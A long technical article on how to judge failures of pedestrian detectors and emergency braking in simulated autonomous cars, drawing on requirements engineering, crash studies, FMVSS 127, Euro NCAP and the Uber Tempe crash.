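For a car at 15 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the ranking might look like this, ignoring reaction time and swerving:

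| Pedestrian steps out at | Braking needed | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.8 m/s² | Gentle or hard braking |
| 20 m | 5.6 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 14.1 m | 8 m/s² | Full braking at once |
| 10 m | 11.3 m/s² | None |

A collision in any of the first three rows indicates a fault, and a collision in the third is the least likely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues would not count collisions in the fourth row.

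They would also drop tests that are too easy. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle joins a main road while another car approaches at the same speed. The two can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merging point at the same time. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, the ego vehicle can keep its speed, ignore the other car and still pass. In a useful test, the ego vehicle fails unless it changes its speed.

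Li and colleagues concede that working out whether a safe response exists can be as hard as designing the driving software itself. They therefore restrict their method to short encounters in which the ego vehicle has to give way. The other vehicle then only has to follow the traffic rules and does not need to react, so the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions can be calculated.

Even then, testers cannot run only the hardest case, because software that passes it may fail easier ones. Most of the eight open driving systems that Li and colleagues tested were inconsistent in this way. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 14.1 metres, for example, might still hit one at 20. Accident counts can also overstate the variety of failures found. Of 330 scenarios generated by DoppelTest, a tool that lets several copies of the same software drive among each other, 52 ended in accidents,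 but these involved only four distinct situations.

If another driver ignores a stop sign and causes a crash, Li and colleagues do not consider it a failure of the ego vehicle's software. Waymo, by contrast, deliberately includes drivers who run red lights at high speed in its tests, because its taxis will meet them. Waymo's position seems better when the car has time to react, because under Li and colleagues' rule, software that never brakes for a jaywalking pedestrian could pass every test. The rule-breaker's fault is a good reason not to blame the ego vehicle for causing the conflict, but the vehicle should still be judged on how it responds.

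### When the detector fails in an unavoidable collision

None of these rules requires a tester to check whether the detector missed the hazard. In the PeVi tests, cars hit pedestrians in 741 of the 800 runs, and PeVi had missed the pedestrian in 406 of those. The fault rule would count all 741, because contact with a pedestrian is always the ego vehicle's fault. The avoidability rule would remove very few, because the cars kept a constant speed of at most 25 metres per second and so had enough distance to stop in any collision at least two seconds into the run. Neither rule separates the 406 missed pedestrians from the 335 that PeVi detected.

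When the avoidability rule does exclude a collision, it can hide a missed detection. If the same pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, a car that detects them and brakes at once hits them at about 8 metres per second. A car whose detector never reports them hits them at 15 metres per second, with about three and a half times the kinetic energy. Both collisions are unavoidable from the moment the pedestrian steps out, so a study that counts only avoidable collisions discards both.

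Waymo's injury measure can capture some of this difference, because braking before impact reduces harm. But the reference driver also needs time to react, and in three of its six collisions in the Chandler study it had not begun to brake or swerve before contact. In such a run, software that never detected the pedestrian would do no worse than the reference driver. The same software might also miss a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead, where the car could have stopped.

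## The view that a detector answers to its own requirement

Rules based on collisions, near misses or fault all depend on what the car did. A company that supplies only the detector controls neither the brakes nor the driver, so it needs a way to judge the detector separately. On this view, the detector has its own requirement and fails when it doesn't meet it, whether or not the car hits anyone.

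### Dividing up the responsibility

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system is supposed to do, use a short formula to separate these responsibilities:

D, S ⊨ R.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) takes the formula D, S ⊨ R from the software researchers Zave and Jackson and applies it to a simulated car with automatic braking. R is the requirement, which is what people want to be true in the world, such as that cars do not hit pedestrians. S is the specification, which sets out what the machine must do. D stands for the domain assumptions, the facts about roads, weather and people that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊨ means that R must be true whenever D and S are both true.

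They start from the goal that people can use a pedestrian crossing safely, and divide it between two components. The perception component must always detect the crossing, and the braking component must brake whenever there is one. They also state the assumption that the crossing is visible. If it is not visible, the car may fail to stop even though both components meet their specifications.

The same division applies to a pedestrian-warning system. "Avoid hitting pedestrians" is a requirement on the whole vehicle, including its driver, while "detect pedestrians in this area in time" is a requirement on the detector. PeVi's requirement is of the second kind, but it sets no deadline for detection.

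With a warning system, the driver's reaction belongs to D, because the supplier can only assume that drivers respond, whereas with automatic braking the response belongs to S. If a driver ignores a timely warning and hits someone, R is false because D was false, but if an automatic system detects the pedestrian in time and doesn't brake, S was false.

A collision can also happen when D and S are both true. In that case the specification was too weak to guarantee the requirement. Tests of individual components won't reveal this, because every component passes.

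### How early a detection must come

A specification that demands only a yes-or-no detection is too weak in this way. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and assume that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 30 metres before the braking starts and another 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres before it stops, which makes 58.6 metres in all. The warning must therefore come about 2.9 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. In general,

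warning time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration).

An automatic system with a delay of 0.3 seconds needs only 34.6 metres, or about 1.7 seconds. The table shows what happens at 20 metres per second if detection comes earlier or later than that.

| Detection before the car would reach the pedestrian | Speed at impact if the driver brakes | Speed at impact with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
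| 3 s | No impact | No impact |
| 2.5 s | 11 m/s | No impact |
| 2 s | 16 m/s | No impact |
| 1.5 s | 20 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m/s | 14 m/s |

All five rows count as detections, so none is a safety violation under the PeVi definition. In the last two rows, the driver has not started to brake when the car hits the pedestrian, so the warning makes no difference. Automatic braking removes about half of the car's kinetic energy even when the detection comes one second ahead. The same detector could therefore be adequate in a braking system but too slow in a warning system.

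Drivers also need more warning at higher speeds. Under the same assumptions, a driver needs 2.2 seconds at 10 metres per second and 3.3 seconds at 25. PeVi detected the pedestrian in 171 PreScan runs, all at speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, because no PreScan scenario had the car travelling below 10 and PeVi missed every pedestrian at 20 or above. To be useful, those detections had to come at least 2.2 to 2.9 seconds ahead, depending on the speed. Borg and colleagues published the number of detections but not how early each one came.

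Crash records suggest that about a second often decides the outcome. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues analysed 471 reconstructed German crashes in which a car hit a crossing pedestrian, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. Two seconds before impact, the cars were travelling at an average of 37 km/h when the pedestrian came from the right and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. By impact, those averages had fallen by only 4 to 5 km/h. At such speeds, the driver in the example needs a warning 2.2 to 2.4 seconds before impact, so a detection at two seconds would come slightly too late. An automatic system needs only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds and could still stop the car.

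A fixed deadline would be unreasonable for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van one second ahead of the car. Such obstructions are a common problem. Investigators recorded a potential obstruction in 41% of a larger set of 1,017 crashes from the same German database. A workable requirement would set the deadline at the necessary warning time or a short interval after the pedestrian comes into view, whichever is later. A detector that reports the pedestrian 0.2 seconds after they emerge would then pass, even though the car hits them. To prevent that collision, the car would have to drive more slowly near parked vans, and engineers would have to write that into the vehicle's specification.

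Late detection is also a problem in cars already on sale. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes track research for the European crash-test programme. Most cars performed steadily as the testers varied speeds and impact points, but did worse in scenarios that left much less time to react, such as when a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction and met the car near the edge of its front. The researchers attribute the poorer results to late detection and delayed intervention rather than to unavailable systems.

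### Which misses matter

A camera-based detector produces a new list of objects several times a second, so "it missed the pedestrian" can mean that the pedestrian was absent from one list or from all of them.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, examine a car approaching another that has stopped ahead. The detector passes its results to a tracker, a program that stores where objects were and fills short gaps. The tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and they calculate that five more misses lead to a crash. Elsewhere in the case, they assume ten images per second and a speed of 40 km/h. At those values, the 14 misses last 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 15.6 metres.

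A miss rate alone cannot show whether this will happen. Two detectors could each miss the stopped car in 10% of 140 images with different results. If one misses every tenth image, the tracker fills each gap and the approaching car stops, but if the other misses 14 images in a row, the approaching car crashes. Misses tend to cluster, because the fog, darkness or odd angle that hides a car in one image is usually still there in the next. If misses were independent, the chance of missing 14 given images in a row would be about one in 860 million, even at a miss rate of 23%.

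The 23% is close to the miss rate Salvi and colleagues use in their safety calculation. They also assume that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that every miss leads to a crash. Together, these figures imply a crash about every 2.2 kilometres, which is far too often to be a forecast. The calculation treats each missed image as a collision, although the tracker loses an object only after nine misses in a row.

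The position of a missed object matters as well as how long it stays undetected. In their experiments, Salvi and colleagues judge camera images one at a time and call a miss hazardous only if the missed car lies in a marked region ahead, so a parked car overlooked on the far side of the road does not count. This test covers position, while the rule of 14 misses covers duration. A detector's requirement should contain both, for instance by stating that no pedestrian in the warning area may go unreported for longer than half a second. PeVi's requirement specifies the area, but the single yes-or-no value per run leaves out the duration.

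The figure of 14 would be too lenient for many pedestrians. A tracker can fill a gap only for an object that the detector has already found, so it cannot help with someone who has just stepped out from between parked cars. Each image in which the detector misses that person delays the first detection, and a car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres every tenth of a second.

### A braking system that missed children

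Bennaceur and colleagues tested what happens when engineers trace failures back to the formula, using a method called REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"). The test car, simulated in CARLA, used a popular object detector, YOLOv5, and a simple controller that braked when the detector reported a pedestrian with enough confidence. A search program combined pedestrian size, clothing, crossing direction and weather into scenarios, and favoured those that led to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking.

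Bennaceur and colleagues call a failure valid if it happens under conditions in which the system is meant to work, and spurious if it happens outside them. They treat a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the system's limits have not been properly defined. Drivers do meet fog at 50% of the simulator's scale, so failures there are valid. This filter differs from the avoidability rule, which excludes collisions that no car could have prevented. REAL may exclude a run in which a car could easily have stopped, and it may count a failure as valid even if it was physically unavoidable.

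The clearest failure concerned children. With weather and clothing held constant, the system consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was more stable. In five runs with 50% fog, it missed the child every time. Children do cross roads, so Bennaceur and colleagues count these failures as valid. They then tried several repairs:

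| Change | Was the detector changed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger version of the detector | Yes | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking continued at short distances |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Yes | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retraining on 50 examples of failures | Yes | Very little improvement |
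| Graded braking | No | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

With graded braking, the car begins to brake when the detector is 30% confident that it has found a pedestrian, and brakes fully above 85%. The car hit the child in 2 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, which is still far below 100%.

This repair greatly improved the car's result under a collision rule but did not improve the detector, which still gave children the same low confidence as before. An engineer who saw only the collision counts might conclude that the detector now recognised children, and then install it in another car whose controller requires a higher confidence.

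The experiment also shows that whether a hazard counts as "detected" depends on the confidence level required. If the old controller required 60% confidence and the detector identified a child with only 40%, that counted as a missed detection. Under graded braking, the same 40% is enough to start slowing the car. A requirement for a detector must therefore state the minimum confidence, along with the area and the deadline.

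A lower confidence level usually brings more false alarms. When Bennaceur and colleagues adjusted the detector and its thresholds, the car missed fewer children but braked unnecessarily more often. They give no count of unnecessary braking for the graded version, so the fall to 8% measures only the benefit. Gentle braking at 30% confidence may be worthwhile if it is rare and mild, but not if the car keeps slowing for harmless objects such as litter bins.

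The researchers attribute the larger detector's late braking to its longer processing time, but most of the delay probably had another cause, perhaps confidence that was still too low at short range. Processing time rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers only about 3 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The evaluation was also small, and the researchers set the requirements themselves without consulting drivers or car makers, as they acknowledge.

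Besides repairing S, engineers can make the formula hold again by changing D, which means narrowing the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Bennaceur and colleagues do this in one of their repairs by setting explicit limits on visibility. Salvi and colleagues narrow the conditions for their detector by excluding certain very dark, low-contrast night scenes on city streets and one type of overcast daytime scene. About 13% of their validation images then fell outside the permitted conditions.

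Narrowing D is reasonable if the car can recognise when it leaves those conditions and hand over or slow down. Otherwise it only stops failures from being counted. PeVi's supplier could eliminate every violation at 72 km/h or more by declaring that PeVi works only below that speed, but a driver at 80 km/h who did not know about the limit would be no safer.

### The detector that always warns

The PeVi definition of a safety violation does not count false alarms. A device that reported a pedestrian at every moment would therefore have had no safety violations in the 800 PeVi scenarios, compared with 465 for PeVi. But drivers would soon ignore it, and the assumption in D that they respond to warnings would no longer hold.

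A requirement can close this loophole by forbidding false alarms too. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system called SMIRK. Its main requirement is that SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out failing to brake for a pedestrian in danger. The "only if" rules out braking for a shadow or for someone waiting safely on the pavement, so a system that always brakes would meet the first condition but not the second.

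The word "imminent" in SMIRK's requirement needs a numerical definition, just as "close" and "risk of collision" did for PeVi. The requirement describes when the car should brake, so engineers also have to derive from it what the detector must report and when.

All 800 PeVi scenarios were critical, so they could not show how often PeVi warns unnecessarily. Testing the "only if" part of the requirement takes harmless scenes, such as empty streets, statues, and people who walk up to the kerb and stop. A search could also look for such scenes, but its fitness function would have to reward warnings in runs where the pedestrian stays far from the car's path.

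Harmless moments are so common in driving that even a small error rate produces many false reports. If a detector processes ten images per second and wrongly reports a pedestrian in one image out of 1,000, it produces 36 false reports an hour. Engineers can suppress most isolated errors by requiring the detector to report a pedestrian in three consecutive images, but this delays real detections by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

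Part of the conflict would remain even with a perfect detector. At 20 metres per second, the driver in the earlier example needs a warning 2.9 seconds before the collision. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second is then 4.4 metres from the point of collision, possibly on the pavement, and may be about to stop. A system that warns about everyone in that position will often warn about people who were never going to cross, but a warning given only once they step into the road will often be too late for the driver. Automatic braking eases the conflict because it can start as late as 1.7 seconds before the collision, when the pedestrian is 2.6 metres away.

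Salvi and colleagues measured a similar trade-off for monitors, programs that watch conditions such as weather and brightness and intervene when they predict that the detector will fail. A monitor based on a neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it also intervened unnecessarily in 77% of the images. The researchers' own monitor, which uses human-readable rules, intervened unnecessarily in only 3% of the images but caught none of the hazardous misses. The test included only about a dozen such misses, so the 85% is a rough figure. The neural network would rank far ahead if monitors were judged only on missed hazards, but a car that followed it could seldom rely on its own detector.

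### Warnings and contact in official requirements

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but does not recognise a child in fog. Developers have to look for the conditions that expose such weaknesses and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no minimum warning time or permitted number of collisions, so each developer must choose and defend those values. Borg and colleagues cited the standard in 2020, while it was still a candidate, in support of testing by simulation. ISO published the full version in 2022.

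The US rule on emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, is much more specific. According to its text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a car approaching another from behind must give a forward collision warning and then brake automatically so that it does not hit the vehicle ahead. A car fails if it makes contact, even after a warning, or if it stops in time without giving one. This requirement sets the order of warning and braking but no interval between them, so it does not guarantee the driver time to react.

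The 2024 final rule, published on the US government site govinfo, has a separate no-contact requirement for pedestrians and also a requirement on false activation. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists two tests for false activation: the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and it drives between two vehicles that stand outside its path. A system that always brakes would fail both, but neither test includes a pedestrian who stops at the kerb.

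The rule never tests the detector separately, but engineers can work out what the detector must do. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second. With the delay and braking assumed above, a car at that speed can stop in time only if the detector reports the pedestrian at least 35 metres ahead, day or night.

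Car makers do not have to comply with the rule yet. The original deadline for most of them was September 2029. A November 2024 amendment, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in the obstructed-pedestrian test, but left the main requirements in place. The industry's trade association went to court over the rule in January 2025, and Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the case was on hold.

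On 24 November 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed to move the deadline to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment, although the title of the press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. The agency says that cars of model year 2025 have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Detection must happen earlier at high speed and is harder in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

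Euro NCAP's revised rating scheme, in use since January 2026, awards points for avoiding the collision, reducing the impact speed and the timing of the warning, so a car can earn points for a useful response even if it doesn't prevent the collision. A working draft of the test programme, which Palao and colleagues reproduce, gives separate speed ranges for automatic braking and warnings in some scenarios. For a pedestrian walking along the road, the ranges are 10 to 60 km/h for braking and 50 to 80 km/h for warnings. The draft lists no separate warning range for crossing pedestrians. This fits with drivers' reaction times, since a warning seldom leaves enough time to react to someone who walks into the road from the side.

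The new scheme also checks whether the system still works when test conditions change slightly. For collisions with something ahead, about 10% of the points depend on these variations. Some affect the movement of the car or the other road user, such as a slightly different speed or starting position, and others affect perception, such as rain, glare, dark clothing or roadside clutter. Euro NCAP verifies performance under the movement variations on the track. For perception, it relies mainly on the manufacturers' own data and accepts some loss of performance as long as the function remains available.

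Palao and colleagues argue that a rating need not trace a failure to a particular component. For consumer testing, they consider it "of limited value" to know whether perception, tuning or some other design choice caused a poor result. The parts of modern systems are closely connected, and machine learning may soon handle decisions as well as perception, which would make failures even harder to trace to one part. In their own research, changes to the other road user's speed, heading or starting position worsened results more overall than changes to appearance or surroundings. Euro NCAP classes these changes in movement and position as tests of decision and control, but a pedestrian who starts from a different place may also come into the camera's view later, so perception could contribute to the failure.

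This position is sound for someone choosing a car, because a buyer cannot replace the detector. It does not help a supplier such as IEE, which sells PeVi to several car makers and cannot know how each will use its output. If one maker's car brakes at 30% confidence and another's waits for 85%, the same detector may get a good rating in the first and a poor one in the second. The supplier can compare the two only if it has a requirement for the detector that specifies the area, deadline, confidence and permitted rate of false alarms.

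## How often collisions follow from undetected hazards

Testers could evaluate a detector by counting collisions alone if nearly every collision came from a missed hazard and nearly every missed hazard led to a collision. The PeVi runs cannot show whether both conditions hold, because PeVi cannot brake and the simulated car hit every pedestrian that PeVi detected. Software that can act on what it detects provides better evidence.

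### Collisions with objects the software had found

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined four end-to-end planners using the nuScenes collection of recorded drives. Each planner plans the car's path for the next three seconds and lists the objects it detects, so the researchers could check whether it had detected the object that its path ran into.

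| Planner | "Collisions" | Object not detected | Object detected | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 376 | 10.6% | 85.1% | 4.3% |
| VAD | 463 | 20.7% | 70.8% | 8.4% |
| GenAD | 457 | 12.7% | 81.8% | 5.5% |
| SparseDrive | 445 | 13.0% | 80.4% | 6.5% |

The last column covers things such as debris, which the nuScenes detection benchmark does not evaluate. When a planner had detected an object but hit it anyway, it had either predicted the object's movement wrongly or predicted it well and chosen a bad path. Xiong and colleagues do not separate these two causes. At least seven in ten of the collisions in the table did not involve a missed object.

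These collisions were hypothetical, because human drivers had driven the recorded routes and no car followed the planners' proposed paths. The researchers count a collision when a proposed path comes within 1 metre of a road user's recorded position at that moment, which is closer to a near miss than to an impact. VAD's paths met this definition in 7.69% of the samples. By VAD's own measure, which counts overlapping outlines, the collision rate at three seconds was 0.35%.

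The samples also overlap in time, so one dangerous situation can be counted as several collisions in a row. The hundreds of collisions for each planner come from only 67 to 115 separate episodes.

The definition of "detected" is generous. An object counts as detected if the planner reports it with a score of at least 0.2 and places it within 2 metres of its true centre. That tolerance is twice the 1-metre margin that defines a collision, so a planner can avoid a car's estimated position and still come too close to the real car. In the table, this counts as a collision with a detected object, even though the detector's error caused it.

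GenAD labels trucks, buses and trailers as cars, and Xiong and colleagues count these as detections. Requiring the correct label would raise GenAD's undetected share from 12.7% to 32.4%. UniAD's share may be too low because it excludes any vehicles that UniAD overlooked in 1,369 of the 6,019 recorded moments. The researchers left out those moments because UniAD was not tracking any vehicle.

Stricter definitions would raise the undetected share, but a test in which the car follows its own plan also suggests that detection is often not the main problem. NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images from recorded scenes, includes scenarios with a stationary road user ahead. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier results in which UniAD, without its optional collision-avoidance step, crashed in 87.8% of these runs. A car that instead followed a simple rule, braking whenever UniAD's perception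 reported something in a corridor ahead, crashed in 9.6%. In most of UniAD's crashes, its perception had probably provided enough information to stop.

The car controlled by the rule crashed in every run where the other vehicle approached from the front or the side. The rule reacts only once something enters the corridor, so those runs do not show whether UniAD had detected the other vehicle in time.

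Wang and colleagues' analysis of Pylot gives a similar picture, since perception errors alone accounted for few of its collisions.

### What "detected" meant in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Whether the system detected her depends on which step of its processing counts as detection.

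| Step | Time before impact |
|---|---|
| The sensors registered an object | 5.6 s |
| The software classified it as a pedestrian | Never |
| The software predicted that it would be fully in the car's path | 1.2 s |
| The software began to slow the car | 0.2 s |

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 110 metres ahead. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs less than 30 metres to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions, which it needed to predict where she was going.

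The software predicted the collision late, and Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre because the company was concerned about false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (about 17 metres per second). By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed to about 7 metres per second. The human operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

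A tester who checks only whether the sensors registered something would record the Herzberg crash as a collision with a detected hazard. PeVi requires the system to detect pedestrians, so never recognising Herzberg as one would be a safety violation. Xiong and colleagues would count her as undetected, because they accept one type of vehicle labelled as another but not a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle. None of these classifications covers the one-second pause, which was a separate fault.

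A detector can label an object correctly but too late. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) and averaged the confidence of five detectors. They required this average to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the distance they calculated for a comfortable stop on a dry road.

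In one run, in clear weather, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average confidence was almost zero at 25.55 metres and reached 0.75 only when the car was less than 13.55 metres away. A car at this speed covers 13.4 metres in a second, so a system with a one-second reaction time would barely have begun to brake when the car reached the sign. In another run, on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. A single yes-or-no value for the whole run would record a detection in both cases.

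Vassilev and colleagues did not let the car respond to the sign, so their results show late detection but not how often it causes harm.

### How often a missed hazard leads to harm

Researchers measure the harm from missed detections by deleting objects from the detector's output and observing what the car does. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl did this in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), using a simulated car whose adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking both followed simple rules. The deletions imitated attacks in which somebody places objects by the road to confuse the car's laser sensor.

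When no detections were deleted, the car never crashed while following another vehicle on a highway. The car crashed in 27.3% of runs when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 18 metres in that time.

In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the smallest gap fell below 1 metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without deletions. A collision count would leave out most of this effect.

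Nearly three quarters of the highway runs with an undetected vehicle still ended without a collision. The collision rate also depended on the controller, falling from 27.3% to 9.4% when Ganiuly and colleagues made the car slow down whenever detections became unstable. Like the graded braking that protected children in the REAL experiment, this change made the car safer without improving its detector.

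The exact percentages deserve little weight. Ganiuly and colleagues do not name their simulator or say how many runs contained a deletion. They report 120 normal runs of each scenario, but 2.3% of 120 is not a whole number. Their emergency brake acts when the time to collision (TTC) falls below 1.2 seconds. It acted in 6.1% of the normal runs, yet the lowest TTC in any of those runs was 1.6 seconds, which is possible only if the car's estimate of TTC was too low.

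Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) report a much larger experiment in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car had to find a gap between five other cars at a junction without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 with one of six kinds of perception error, such as a missed car, a phantom car or delayed information.

Missed cars had the largest effect on collisions, raising the odds (the probability of a collision divided by the probability of none) to 5.2 times the normal value. The published regression figures imply that about 1.3% of normal runs ended in a collision, compared with about 6% of runs in the missed-car group.

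Many of the runs behind that 6% contained no missed car, so it is not the probability that a missed car leads to a crash. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once at the start of each run whether to hide a car throughout, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. If each level had the same number of runs, the program would have hidden a car in 18.2% of them. In the other half, the program decided again about every 14.5 milliseconds, so the car could vanish and reappear many times.

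A rough correction is possible for the runs with a single decision, but only for all six kinds of error together. These runs had 3.86 times the normal odds of a collision, or a collision rate of about 4.8%. If the runs without an active error crashed at the normal rate of 1.3%, those with one must have crashed about 20% of the time.

Errors involving the first or second crossing car raised the odds of a collision to five or six times the normal value, while errors involving the third reduced them to about a quarter of it. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference to the particular speeds and positions in their scenario. The figure for the third car combines missed and phantom cars, so it does not show that failing to detect that car made the crossing safer.

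Their distance results are harder to accept. The smallest distance to another car averaged 8.62 metres in normal runs and was 1.73 metres lower in the runs with a single decision. Errors were active in only 18.2% of those runs, so even if every one of these had ended at a distance of zero, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres. Something other than the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results seem less affected, since the odds of a collision did not rise at error probabilities of 1% and 5%.

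### Why the figures do not combine into one rate

The planner results suggest that a collision is poor evidence that the detector missed a hazard, and the deletion experiments suggest that a run without a collision is poor evidence that it missed nothing. Both conclusions are reasons not to use collisions to test a detector, and neither depends on the exact percentages.

It is tempting to go further and calculate how many collisions on the road come from misses. Let m be the share of hazards that the detector misses, a the probability of a collision after a miss, and b the probability of a collision after a detection. Then

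share of collisions that follow a miss = ma ÷ (ma + (1 − m)b).

The deletion experiments give only rough values for a, in their own scenarios. The other two numbers are missing. Suppose that a is 25% and b is 0.5%:

| Hazards missed | Hazards that end in a collision | Collisions that follow a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.95% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.52% | 5% |

With the same car and hazards, the share of collisions that follow from undetected hazards falls from 85% to 5% as the detector improves. Collision counts also become less useful for testing the detector, because reducing missed hazards from 10% to 1% cuts collisions by three quarters, but a further tenfold reduction cuts them by less than a third.

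One study's missing numbers cannot be filled in from another because the studies measure different events. Xiong and colleagues count a collision when a planned path passes too close to a road user, while Nascimento and colleagues count simulated contact with another car. Ganiuly and colleagues remove a vehicle that the car was already following, whereas a planner may never have detected the object in its path.

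*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car that keeps planning as it drives can compensate for perception errors. A test that only compares detections with ground truth cannot show which errors would have changed the car's response. The nuScenes results have a related limit because the plans were scored without being driven, so the planner could not correct a bad path half a second later.

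*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and response in a mathematical model. A hazard in the model is a situation that requires braking, which the car may detect on time, detect late or overlook. An overlooked hazard can resolve itself, for instance when the car ahead speeds up again, and a detected one can still end in an accident.

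In one calculation, a car that initially overlooks one hazard in 1,000 but otherwise responds perfectly has about a 0.1% probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours of driving. In another, where the car detects every hazard but sometimes responds wrongly, the probability is 1.2%.

This does not show that bad responses cause more accidents than missed hazards on real roads, because Popov and colleagues chose the failure rates themselves and consider one miss in 1,000 very optimistic. The first calculation also assumes that the car detects every missed hazard after a short delay and cannot crash before then. With more misses or longer delays, perception failures would cause a larger share of accidents.

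### An experiment that could settle the question

Directly measuring how often undetected hazards lead to collisions would require a complete driving system whose detector works from simulated sensor data. The encounters would have to come from realistic traffic, because deliberately searching for crashes would distort both rates. In each run, testers would record when the system first registered the hazard, classified it correctly, predicted a conflict and began to brake. They would record collisions and near misses separately.

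They would then repeat every collision that involved a late or missed detection, but give the planner the hazard's true position and type from the moment it became visible. If the car no longer crashed, the detection failure had contributed to the collision. If it still crashed, better detection alone would not have prevented it. They would need to run each version several times, since driving software such as Apollo can behave differently in identical runs.

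The same runs would also show how often a missed hazard is followed by a collision or near miss. Testers would count these outcomes across all encounters with a missed hazard, including those that ended safely. To see how many of the outcomes the misses caused, they would also repeat these runs with the hazards' true positions.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. Testers need about 400 collisions to estimate the share that follow a missed detection to within 5 percentage points. If one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision, they need about 400,000 runs. At two minutes each, the average for PeVi in PreScan, these would take one computer about a year and a half, or 100 computers less than a week. The repetitions would add to this, and a new detector or controller would require a new set of runs.

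## Whether the verdicts survive a change of simulator

A verdict on a simulated run is useful only if it describes the system under test. It may instead reflect how the simulator models the movement of pedestrians and cars and what sensors pick up. PeVi had almost the same number of safety violations in both simulators, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, but the scenarios came from a separate search in each. To compare individual runs, Borg and colleagues reran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other.

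### The same runs in the other simulator

All 800 scenarios were critical in the simulator where the search found them. The table shows what became of them in the other one.

| Original verdict | Runs | Critical, pedestrian missed | Critical, pedestrian detected | No longer critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC** | | | | |
| Safety violation | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Critical, pedestrian detected | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
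| **From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan** | | | | |
| Safety violation | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Critical, pedestrian detected | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

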